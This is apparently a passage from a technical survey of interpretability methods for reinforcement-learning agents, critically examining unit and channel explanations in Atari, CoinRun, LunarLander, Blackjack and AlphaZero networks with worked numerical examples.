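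The clusters made sense to a person who knew the games. In Seaquest, states with low oxygen were grouped together, as were states where the agent had collected a diver. In Breakout, the clusters followed the digging of a tunnel through the bricks, and in Pacman they followed the number of bricks left to eat. But some distinctions were irrelevant to how one should play. For example, Seaquest states with three-digit scores were separated from those with four-digit scores.

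The maps also show that a network can distinguish a situation without valuing it properly. Pacman states with a visible bonus box formed their own cluster, yet the network gave them a low value. The box is worth 100 points, but reward clipping cut this to 1. The Seaquest network separated states with a collected diver from other states, but did not assign them higher values.

None of this is evidence about single units, because t-SNE uses only the distances between whole lists of activities. Suppose that one network has a unit that rises from 2 to 4 when the agent picks up a diver, and another network has two units that each rise from 1.41 to 2.83. The lists of activities before and after the pickup are 2 apart in both networks, since √(1.41² + 1.41²) ≈ 2. The map would look the same whether the layer had one diver unit or spread the information over all 512 units.

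*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) argues that t-SNE clusters mean little to people without a background in machine learning. It instead uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a particular decision. Like t-SNE maps, saliency maps describe the network as a whole and don't identify what any one unit detects.

### Units tuned to scenarios in MinAtar

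A more recent report of specialised units comes from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games played on a 10-by-10 grid. Wu and Ren (2025), in *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions*, trained networks in which each layer makes its own value estimate and learns from its own error, without passing corrections back to earlier layers. The network receives a candidate action along with the observation. Each layer's Q-value is the standard deviation of a list of numbers, yᵢ, that it computes from its hidden units:

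Q(s, a) = √(average of (yᵢ − μ)²)

where μ is the mean of the list. In Breakout this method reached an average return of 88, compared with 27 for DQN.

Wu and Ren then plotted the 20 most active units of the first layer in Breakout. These units tended to be more active when the candidate action was to move towards the side where the ball was approaching. Across 100 states, most of the 20 had similar activity for left and right moves, but a few were clearly more active for one. Wu and Ren suggest that the training method may encourage specialised units that each detect a certain kind of good situation.

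The method partly produces the first of these patterns. A higher Q-value requires a wider spread among the yᵢ, which larger hidden activities can easily produce, so we should expect more activity for the better action whatever the individual units detect. The differences between units are more interesting, but because the action is an input, a unit that is more active for "move left" on average may be responding to the action alone. To count as a detector for "ball on the left, moving left", it would have to stay inactive when the ball is on the right and the candidate action is still "move left". Wu and Ren do not report a selectivity score that would test this for any unit, and they chose only the 20 most active of the layer's 400 units.

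## Tracing hidden channels to the value estimate in CoinRun

Patches of screen show what activates a channel, but not whether the value estimate depends on it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied both in an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun. They split each value estimate into contributions from the channels of one hidden layer and worked out what the largest contributors detect. Then they disconnected two of these channels, one for buzzsaws and one for enemies moving left. Deaths from the matching hazard rose about thirtyfold in each case, although the agent kept some of its ability to avoid buzzsaws.

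### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level at random. The agent starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. To reach it, the agent must get past stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Colliding with any obstacle kills the agent. The level ends when the agent dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

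The observation is one 64 by 64 pixel colour image with the agent always in the centre. Because a single image can't show motion, the game paints two small squares in the top left corner to show the agent's horizontal and vertical velocity. The square for horizontal velocity is black when the agent moves left at full speed and white when it moves right at full speed.

The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, which makes the value easy to interpret. If the bonus counts as 1 and the agent reaches the coin after T steps, the return is 0.999ᵀ, since the discount factor is 0.999. If the agent never reaches the coin, the return is 0. The value is the average of these returns, so it is roughly the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for delay. An agent certain to reach the coin in 100 steps has a value of about 0.90, and one with a 10% risk of dying first has a value of about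 0.81. A value of 0.95 could mean certain success in about 50 steps, or a coin very close by and a 5% risk of dying first. A channel that lowers the value may therefore be responding to danger or to distance.

Hilton and colleagues trained an actor-critic network for about 2 billion time steps. It has five convolutional layers, the first with 16 channels and the others with 32, then two fully connected layers of 256 and 512 units. The last layer has ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the action probabilities. The agent failed about 1 level in 200.

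They also designed the network to be easier to interpret. The most helpful change was using five convolutional layers instead of the 12 in a standard design for this game. This concentrated the channels that detect objects in the third convolutional layer, labelled 2b, instead of spreading them over several layers among channels that are harder to interpret. If the filters move one position at a time, each unit in layer 2b receives input from a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, large enough for an object but not for a whole scene.

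The other layers were much harder to interpret. The earlier ones seemed to respond to memorised colour patterns, and the later ones to mixed combinations of objects. Hilton and colleagues noticed that the arrangement of objects is also what varies from level to level. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features depend on varied training.

### Integrated gradients

In the backgammon network, each hidden unit had a direct weight to the output. Layer 2b is several layers away from the value, so its units have no direct weights to it, and each unit's effect depends on the activities of the others. Attribution methods try to divide the output among the units anyway. To do this for a hidden layer, we can cut the network in two. The first part turns the observation x into a list of the layer's activities, a = A(x), and the second part, F, turns these into the value, so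 V(x) = F(A(x)).

The simplest method multiplies each unit's activity by the gradient, the rate at which the value would change if that activity rose slightly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used this method for an image classifier. The method can fail badly when the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

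Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a path from a baseline to the actual input. They attributed outputs to inputs such as pixels, while Hilton and colleagues applied the method to hidden units. They started with every unit in the layer at zero and raised all the activities in proportion until they reached their actual values:

attribution of unit i = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

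Here α is the fraction of the way along the path. The units' attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual value and the value when every unit in the layer is set to zero.

Suppose a layer has only two units, one for a coin and one for an enemy, and that F = a₁(1 − a₂). The coin raises the value, and the enemy cancels part of that rise. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, F is 0.5.

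For the coin unit, the gradient is 1 − a₂. Along the path this is 1 − 0.5α, which falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 and averages 0.75. Multiplying by the activity of 1 gives an attribution of 0.75. For the enemy unit, the gradient is −a₁, which goes from 0 to −1 and averages −0.5. Multiplying by the activity of 0.5 gives −0.25. The two attributions sum to 0.5, as they should, because F(0) = 0.

| | Integrated gradients | Gradient × activity | Drop in F if the unit is set to zero |
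|---|---|---|---|
| Coin unit | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enemy unit | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient times activity gives 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0 rather than to the value of 0.5. Each number still correctly predicts the effect of setting its unit alone to zero, because F is linear in each unit separately. Integrated gradients are better for dividing up the total, but they don't predict the effect of an ablation. In this example, removing the enemy unit raises the value by 0.5, twice the size of its integrated-gradients attribution.

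The result also depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. In CoinRun, silencing layer 2b gives a value about as large as the average during play. The attributions therefore explain how far the current value is above or below that level. Hilton and colleagues call positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news".

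The path is also a choice. Halving the activations of layer 2b might produce a state that no game screen can cause. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) instead defines attribution for a hidden layer along a path between two inputs, so the layer only passes through states that some input causes. Methods that average over several paths can also give different answers. For the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while a method based on Shapley values from economics gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that certain axioms uniquely justified integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness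 under other sets of axioms.

A smaller issue is numerical accuracy. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. In the two-unit example this gives 0.725 and −0.275, which sum to 0.45 instead of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and recommended checking the sum.

### From attributions to single channels

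Attribution gives a number for every channel at every position, which is too many to inspect for each frame. Hilton and colleagues reduced them with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers as mixtures of a few patterns. NMF approximates a table M as the product of two smaller tables, W and H, where none of the three may contain a negative number. In an example from the American Mathematical Society's *Non-negative Matrix Factorizations*, M contains 2,429 pictures of faces with 361 pixels each. W holds 49 patterns, and H gives the amount of each pattern in each face. Because the patterns can only be added together, they tend to look like parts of a face, which is what attracted Lee and Seung to the method in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*.

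For CoinRun, the table has one row for each position in each of a few thousand observations, and one column for each channel. Every pattern is then a list of 32 weights, one per channel, or in other words a direction. Suppose there were only three channels and three rows:

- (0.6, 0.3, 0)
- (0.2, 0.1, 0)
- (0, 0, 0.5)

Two directions reproduce this table exactly. The first, (2, 1, 0), combines two channels that always contribute together, and is used in amounts of 0.3 and 0.1 for the first two rows. The second, (0, 0, 1), is used in an amount of 0.5 for the last row. A direction like the second, with a single non-zero weight, is called "one-hot" and represents one channel.

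Attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues first separated the positive and negative parts into different rows. The attributions of 0.75 and −0.25 from the earlier example would become (0.75, 0) and (0, 0.25). *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) instead finds groups of neurons in language models using a version of the method that allows negative weights in the directions.

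The directions in layer 2b were close to one-hot, so the factorisation had more or less selected the most relevant single channels rather than mixtures of many. This is some evidence that the network keeps different kinds of information in different channels. But NMF can return one-hot directions whenever channels contribute at different times or places, even if nobody could name what they detect, so naming them requires looking at examples.

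It matters whether the table contains activities or attributions. When Hilton and colleagues factorised activities into 16 directions, the first four seemed to detect short left-facing walls, velocity (or the left edge of the screen), long left-facing walls and the left ends of platforms. The network detects these things, but they aren't necessarily important to the value. Factorising attributions into four directions instead gave channels for:

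- buzzsaws
- coins
- enemies moving left
- the agent or enemies moving right

These are much closer to what a player would care about. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had suggested factorising attributions to find what caused a particular output, but it calculated new groups for each image. Hilton and colleagues used the same directions for every frame, so they could follow a channel through a whole game.

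### How selective the channels are

Hilton and colleagues labeled each direction by hand from the patches that activated it most strongly, so the labels have the weaknesses discussed for Seaquest. Four of the 16 labels for the activity-based directions join two alternatives, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The researchers did not count how often each direction was active with and without its object.

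Synthesising inputs by gradient ascent produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer, although the same method worked on an image classifier. The researchers tried larger and smaller random shifts, penalties on extreme colours, different objectives, and NMF directions as targets instead of single channels. They also retrained the network with randomly generated artwork, added noise to the images, and briefly tried adversarial training. None of this noticeably improved the synthesised inputs. Their explanation is that the network can play CoinRun by recognising small arrangements of pixels, and that such shortcuts are unreliable outside real game screens.

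The coin channel detects different things in different parts of the screen. To test for this, Hilton and colleagues fixed each position in turn and found the observation that most strongly activated the channel there. On the right of the screen, the channel responds strongly to coins. In the top left corner, it responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when that square is white, which means the agent is running right at full speed.

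This needn't be a problem for the network. The agent is always in the centre and the coin is always at the far right of the level, so coins never appear in the left half of an observation. The fully connected layers have separate weights for different positions, so they can treat the same channel as velocity in the corner and as a coin elsewhere. But it does affect how selectivity is measured. If a coin is visible in 10% of frames and the agent runs right at full speed in 60%, independently of each other, a channel that detected both perfectly would have at least one active unit in 64% of frames, and only 16% of those frames would contain a coin. The channel would look like a poor coin detector, yet its units on the right of the screen might respond only to coins. Those units represent the coin, rather than the channel as a whole, so "coin channel" is a slightly misleading name.

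### When a channel responds to the wrong thing

Some of the best evidence about these channels comes from errors. Hilton and colleagues looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate predicted, then checked which channels were contributing. They found two cases where a channel responded to an object that wasn't there.

In one case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The coin channel responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single time step. The buzzsaw channel responded to the agent, which was grey-blue in that level and was crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but most of the effect came from the agent.

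These cases help to separate the effect of the object from that of its usual surroundings. In normal play, the value might rise when a coin appears because the end of the level is near. In the first case there was no coin, so the rise is hard to explain except by something that looked like one. But this is only one frame, and the shape was next to a wall, as coins usually are.

The buzzsaw case is less clear than it looks, because attribution gives strange results in unusual frames. In the buzzsaw frame, most channels had both large positive and large negative attributions, and Hilton and colleagues couldn't explain why. In unusual frames, a significant part of the attribution also often falls outside the directions they extracted. Neither of the agent's errors lasted long enough to affect what it did.

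Hilton and colleagues used the same interface to study levels that the agent failed. In one, a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right and could no longer avoid the buzzsaw by the time it came back into view. The network has no memory, so a channel can't keep representing a buzzsaw once it is out of sight. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show what the method can reveal but not how often it works.

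### Attributions with the wrong sign

Coins usually have positive attributions and enemies negative ones, but not always. In one frame, the buzzsaw channel had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it, which, read literally, would mean that part of the buzzsaw was good for the agent.

Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlation between features is the cause. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimates in ordinary levels, so training does little to favor either. In the second case, the wall would have a negative attribution even though it is a sign of success.

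Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simpler method, the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel. In their CoinRun agent, buzzsaws sometimes seemed to contribute positively, so they used only the size of the attributions. Because coins are correlated with the end of the level, they also moved the coin to test the two separately. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the value was much higher near the end, but a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage. This shows that a value network can do well in CoinRun while depending very little on the coin itself, though the coin channel in layer 2b belongs to a different network and may still be important there.

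### Removing a channel from the network

To test the channels' influence more directly, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights. For a direction v, they calculated the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. Multiplying a list of activities by P removes the part that lies along v and keeps the rest. They built P into the weights of the next convolutional layer, so that nothing along v could get through at any position. Since v was nearly one-hot, this was almost the same as setting every weight from one channel to zero.

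They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the agent. They also ran the original network on levels with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels failed for each reason.

| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw channel removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
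| Left-moving enemy channel removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw channel raised buzzsaw deaths from 37 to 1,276 and left deaths from enemies about the same. The other edit raised deaths from left-moving enemies from 16 to 469 without affecting buzzsaw deaths. If the edits had simply damaged the network, we would expect deaths of every kind to rise. Each channel therefore has a large and fairly specific influence on how the agent plays.

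The second edit was a little less precise than the first. Deaths from right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have failed to react to an enemy moving left that then turned round before the collision. Another possible explanation is that the channel also responds weakly to enemies moving right. Recording which way each enemy was moving in the steps before a collision would help distinguish these explanations.

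Making the buzzsaws invisible blinds the agent to them completely, and it then fails 32.20% of levels because of them. When the buzzsaws are visible but the buzzsaw channel is removed, it fails only 12.76%, so the edit produces about 39% of the increase in failures that invisibility does. The edited agent must still be getting information about buzzsaws from other units. One possible source is the direction labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" in the same layer. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the edit to remove more directions, but couldn't get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities. The remaining information about buzzsaws may be mixed up with things the agent needs for other purposes.

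Hilton and colleagues didn't run a matching test with invisible enemies, so we can't say how much of the network's ability to detect left-moving enemies depends on that one channel. They also didn't report removing the coin channel, so the only evidence for its influence is its attributions and the yellow-brown shape that briefly raised the value.

The editing experiments also measured deaths, not value estimates, and layer 2b is in the trunk that the policy and value outputs share. Hilton and colleagues selected the channels for their contributions to the value, but the policy also depended on them. To confirm that the value estimate depends on the buzzsaw channel to the same extent, they could have run the original and edited networks on the same frames showing a buzzsaw and compared their value estimates.

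## Matching each unit to a logical formula

In Seaquest and CoinRun, researchers named a channel after looking at what activated it. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) automated this step in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each unit, their program searches for a logical formula about the game state that is true when the unit is active and false when it is inactive, and scores the match by Jaccard similarity. The two-legs-down unit in LunarLander, which an earlier version of the paper also reported, scores 0.984. The method comes from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which described units in image classifiers with formulas such as "water or river, but not blue".

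Jiang and colleagues trained DQN agents with three fully connected layers of 64 units each on LunarLander and Blackjack, and both agents played almost optimally. They analysed the last hidden layer. Several of the matches between units and formulas are convincing, but a unit that is active nearly all the time can also get a high score. Their causal experiment changes the game state rather than the unit.

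### Turning numbers into concepts

A LunarLander observation has eight numbers: the horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the angle, the rate of turning, and whether each leg is touching the ground. The leg readings are already yes-or-no, but the other six need cut-offs to become concepts, for example to decide whether a height of 0.7 counts as high. Jiang and colleagues put the cut-offs where the agent's value estimate changes most.

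For each variable, the program takes a set D of recorded states and tries different cut-offs τ. A cut-off splits D into the states at or below it, D_L, and those above it, D_R. The program calculates how much the split reduces the variance of the value estimates:

VR(τ) = Var(D) − [ (|D_L|/|D|) × Var(D_L) + (|D_R|/|D|) × Var(D_R) ]

Here Var is the variance of the value estimates in a set, and |D| is the number of states in that set. A DQN has no V output, so the highest Q-value takes its place.

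Suppose four states have heights of 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 and values of 80, 80, 20 and 20. The variance of the four values is 900. A cut between 0.4 and 1.0 leaves no variance on either side, so it reduces the variance by 900. A cut between 0.2 and 0.4 leaves 80 on one side and 80, 20 and 20 on the other. Those three have a variance of 800, so the reduction is 900 − ¾ × 800 = 300. The program would choose the cut between 0.4 and 1.0 and then look for further cuts within each part.

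Jiang and colleagues chose the number of intervals by replacing each value estimate with the average for its interval and measuring the error. The error fell quickly up to four intervals and slowly after that, so they used four for each of the six continuous variables. These 24 intervals and the two leg readings give 26 basic concepts.

This avoids choosing thresholds by hand, but people still choose the names, which don't always fit. The cut-offs for vertical velocity are −0.66, −0.48 and 0.07. Jiang and colleagues call the third interval, from −0.48 to 0.07, "stable hovering", although it includes falling at a speed of 0.4. Their "far-left region" starts at −0.02 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, so it includes a lander almost exactly in the middle.

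The program also chooses cut-offs for each variable separately, so it can miss distinctions that depend on two of them. Falling fast may be harmless high up but fatal near the ground, and a cut-off for speed alone averages over both cases.

### Searching for a formula

A unit counts as active when its weighted sum is above zero. Across 10,000 recorded states, this gives each unit a pattern of 10,000 ons and offs. Every concept has a pattern of the same length, as does every combination of concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Jiang and colleagues discarded units active in fewer than 5% of states, and used beam search to find a formula for each of the others:

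1. Join every pair of basic concepts with "and" or "or", negate each concept, and score the results.
2. Keep the ten formulas with the highest Jaccard similarity.
3. Join each of the ten to every basic concept, negate each of the ten, and score the results.
4. Keep the best ten again and repeat, up to a length of five, then report the best formula found.

This search examines a few thousand formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives a way to count how many are possible. For 26 concepts, it yields about 650 million formulas of up to five concepts, counting different orders separately. A pair of concepts that becomes useful only when a third is added may never reach the top ten.

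La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula, and applied it to image classifiers. When concepts could overlap, 10 to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. LunarLander's concepts overlap constantly, because every state has a height, a speed and an angle. When beam search misses the best formula, the reported score is too low, and the formula it returns may misrepresent what the unit responds to.

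### Three units in LunarLander

Unit 19 has the simplest formula, "left leg down and right leg down", and a score of 0.984. Its activity is about 7.9 when both legs are on the ground and drops to zero as soon as the lander lifts off. Both leg readings are already in the observation, so the network only had to combine two inputs. A landed craft is also low, upright and nearly still, so a formula about height and speed might score almost as well. Switching the leg readings on and off while keeping everything else fixed would show whether the unit responds to the readings themselves.

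Unit 41 has the highest reported score, 0.999, and a much longer formula. It is true in any of these situations:

- The right leg is off the ground, and the lander is either turning in the negative direction or moving sideways at a velocity between −0.34 and 0.48.
- The lander is moving right faster than 0.48.
- The lander is in the highest of the four height intervals, called Y4.

Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a detector of "high-energy" states, meaning high up or moving fast, but "off the ground" would be a better name. The range from −0.34 to 0.48 includes zero, so a lander hovering motionless just above the ground satisfies the formula. In flight, the formula is false only if the lander is below Y4, moving left faster than 0.34, and turning in the positive direction. Once the right leg is down, it is true only if the lander is sliding fast to the right.

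Unit 9 scores 0.840 with the formula "left leg down or left of −0.02, and not in Y4". Jiang and colleagues call it a monitor for the low-altitude left region, but the left-leg condition can also hold on the right.

The meaning of "low altitude" is also unclear, because the paper is inconsistent about where Y4 starts. The table of cut-offs gives 0.52, 0.91 and 1.37 for height, so Y4 should start at 1.37, but the explanations of units 9 and 41 both use 0.91. If 1.37 is correct, "not in Y4" excludes only the top of the height range, which runs from 0 to 1.5, and unit 9 has little to do with being low. The discrepancy matters less for unit 41, since the rest of its formula covers most of the flight.

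### What counts as a high score

Jaccard similarity depends heavily on how often the unit is active and the formula is true. If the two are unrelated, and are on in fractions p and q of the states, the expected score is

pq / (p + q − pq)

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved this for data on which species live in which places. The expected score is 0.03 if both fractions are 5%, 0.33 if both are 50%, and 0.90 if both are 95%.

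A search can score even higher with a formula that is always true, such as "low or not low", which reveals nothing about what the unit responds to. The formula's score equals the fraction of states in which the unit is active, so it scores 0.99 for a unit active in 99% of states. The 5% filter doesn't prevent this, because it only removes units that are nearly always inactive.

Unit 41 might score well only because its formula is true for most of the flight. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the unit is active, but the result for unit 19 puts an upper limit on it. Unit 19 passed the filter, so it was active in at least 500 of the 10,000 states, and its score of 0.984 means both legs must have been down in at least 492 of those. Unit 41's formula should be false in nearly all of these 492 states, because a landed craft is neither high up nor moving fast. Unit 41's score of 0.999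 allows at most about ten mismatches in 10,000 states, so the unit must also have been inactive in at least 480 or so. An always-true formula could therefore score no more than about 0.95, so the match for unit 41 is real.

The conditions about speed and turning might account for only a handful of states, though, because the search accepts a longer formula if it raises the score at all. Comparing the full formula's score with the score for "right leg off the ground" alone would show how much those conditions add.

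A simple safeguard is to also score how well the states where the unit is silent match those where the formula is false. Two unrelated patterns that are each on 95% of the time score 0.90 for activity but only 0.03 for silence. By the reasoning above, unit 41 would score about 0.98 or better for silence. Another option is correlation, which is zero for unrelated patterns however often they are on. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures on units with known concepts, correlation ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones more reliably than the other measures, including Jaccard similarity.

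The same problem appears in the work that the method comes from, where Mu and Andreas also analysed a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Unit 473 of that model scores 0.586, more than any other unit they show, yet they label it "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, and most sentence pairs meet those conditions. A unit that responds to "nobody" in the second sentence is far easier to understand but scores only 0.465.

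La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found a similar pattern in an image classifier. They divided each unit's activity into five ranges and searched for a formula to match each range. Formulas for the lowest range had the best average score, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest. But in 93% of the units they checked, the formula for the lowest range was a catch-all such as "black or blue or grey". On untrained networks, the search returned such catch-alls for every range.

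Jiang and colleagues report no such test on an untrained network, though it would be especially useful for LunarLander. The observation has only eight numbers, and every unit receives information from all of them, so even units with random weights should partly track height or leg contact. Trained units' scores matter only to the extent that they exceed that level.

The scores also cannot be compared directly with those for image classifiers, because the cut-offs differ. Mu and Andreas counted a unit in their classifier as active only for its top 0.5% of pixels, and the average score was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. La Rosa and colleagues point out that making formulas longer is enough to raise the score. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a description on data that was not used to find it, but Jiang and colleagues appear to have used the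 same 10,000 states for both.

### Five units in Blackjack

In Blackjack, the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The player can hit (take another card) or stick (stop). The observation consists of the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player has a usable ace, meaning one that can count as 11. All three are already discrete, so each possible value is a concept.

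The rules also let us calculate how often some of the formulas are true. The version used here, Farama Foundation's *Blackjack*, draws every card with replacement, so all 169 ordered pairs of card ranks are equally likely as a first hand. The table compares each reported score with the score expected from an unrelated unit that is active as often as the formula is true. The last two columns give the unit's weights to the two outputs.

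| Unit | Formula | Score | True in first hands | Score by chance | Weight to stick | Weight to hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 35% | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 13 | Total is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 15% | 0.08 | −0.81 | −0.35 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 54% | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 6 | Total is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 88% | 0.78 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| 60 | Total is 20 without a usable ace, or 21, and dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | 4% | 0.02 | −0.148 | −0.268 |

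The agent also sees hands after taking extra cards, which would change these percentages somewhat, but units 28, 13 and 17 score far above chance and their weights make sense. Unit 28 raises the estimate for sticking more than the estimate for hitting, which suits a hand that another card would probably take over 21. Unit 13 lowers both estimates, but it lowers the one for sticking more, so it favours hitting on a small total.

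Unit 6 has the same score as unit 17, but the evidence that it matches its formula is much weaker, because a unit that was always active would score about 0.88 with unit 6's formula. Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting the chance score, which leaves 0.71 for unit 28 and 0.11 for unit 6. If unit 6 is always active, only about 0.01 is left.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that unit 60 lowers the value in "almost-lost situations", but 20 and 21 are the two best totals, and at worst a 21 ties. Unit 28 is also active for these hands, so unit 60 might be correcting an estimate that other units have pushed too high. With a score of 0.60, though, the unit and the formula disagree in 40% of the states where at least one of them is on, so the unit may have little to do with this formula.

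### Changing the hand instead of the unit

To show that these units cause the agent's decisions, Jiang and colleagues changed the game state so that a unit's formula became false. When the agent had a total of 20 against the dealer's 9, unit 28 had an activity of 2.04 and the agent chose to stick. When they changed the total to 14, the unit's weighted sum fell to −1.03, which silenced it, and the agent chose to hit. Units 13 and 17 were also silenced when their formulas became false, and the agent's action changed each time.

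Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on unit 5 in LunarLander, whose formula mainly requires the lander to be to the right of 0.23. Moving the lander from 0.27 to −0.24 silenced the unit, and the agent switched from the left engine to the main engine. They conclude that the explanations are causal and not just correlational.

The tests support part of this. Changing the total while keeping the dealer's card fixed shows that unit 28 responds to the total itself, not to something that usually accompanies it. This is better evidence of a response than counting matches in recorded games, although each test uses only one pair of states. The move in LunarLander is also large, from one side of the middle to the other. A move from 0.24 to 0.22 would test whether the unit switches near the cut-off.

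But the tests don't show that the unit caused the change of action. Any competent player sticks on 20 and hits on 14 against a 9. The agent would do the same even if unit 28 had no connection to the outputs, because changing the total can also change the activity of the other 63 units in the layer. Mu and Andreas warned against treating such formulas as proof of causation.

The output weights give a rough idea of what each unit contributes. At an activity of 2.04, unit 28 adds 2.04 × 0.37 = 0.75 to the estimate for sticking and 2.04 × 0.16 = 0.33 to the estimate for hitting, which raises sticking relative to hitting by about 0.43. For comparison, the true values can be calculated from the rules, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Sticking on 20 against a 9 is worth about 0.76 and hitting about −0.85, a difference of 1.61.

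| Unit | Original hand | Agent's action | Unit's push towards that action | True advantage of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 against 9 | Stick | 0.43 | 1.61 |
| 13 | 6 against 9 | Hit | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 17 | 15 against 9 | Hit | 0.13 | 0.07 |

If the agent's estimates are close to the true values, silencing unit 28 alone would not stop the agent from sticking on 20, but silencing unit 13 or unit 17 would change its action. All three units passed the test of changing the hand, yet the decision probably depends on only some of them.

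A direct test would keep the total at 20 and set unit 28 to zero, its activity when the total is 14. If the agent then hit, the unit would be necessary for the decision to stick at 20. The reverse test would keep the total at 14 and set the unit to 2.04, to see whether that alone makes the agent stick. Other researchers have removed single units from game-playing networks by setting them to zero, but Jiang and colleagues report only changes to the state.

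### Wider networks match less well

Jiang and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes, all of which solved the same task. The average Jaccard similarity between units and their best formulas fell steadily as the layers became wider, and was highest in networks with three layers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a wider network spreads what it has learned over more units, so each unit corresponds less closely to anything a person could name.

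That is plausible, but the base rate could produce the same trend. Suppose the average unit is active in 80% of states in a narrow network and in 50% in a wide one. An always-true formula would score 0.8 in the narrow network and 0.5 in the wide one, so the average score could fall without any unit becoming less specific. Reporting how often the units are active at each width, or repeating the comparison with correlation, would show whether this explains the result.

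Jiang and colleagues chose layers of 64 units because units in larger networks matched logical formulas less closely, so the reported matches come from a network picked partly for being easy to interpret. They describe only a few of its units in detail. By comparison, a DQN for Atari games has 512 units in its last hidden layer.

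## Single units or whole layers: chess and other board games

The LunarLander agent has 64 units in its last hidden layer, few enough to search for a formula for each one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has 16,384 units in each of 20 layers. Researchers studying networks this large have mostly looked for concepts in whole layers, and have found many, including threats of checkmate. There is much less evidence that single units represent concepts. Some units in AlphaZero's first layer respond to small patterns of pieces, but the main study of AlphaZero didn't test whether any single unit represents a concept such as king safety. In a newer chess network, players found single units much less consistent than features that an auxiliary network extracted from the same layers.

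### How a linear probe works

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a chess network that learned only by playing itself. Its value output predicts the result of the game and shares 20 layers with a policy output. During games, AlphaZero combines the network with a search through possible continuations, but they probed only the network. Each layer has 256 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, so every unit corresponds to a square of the board.

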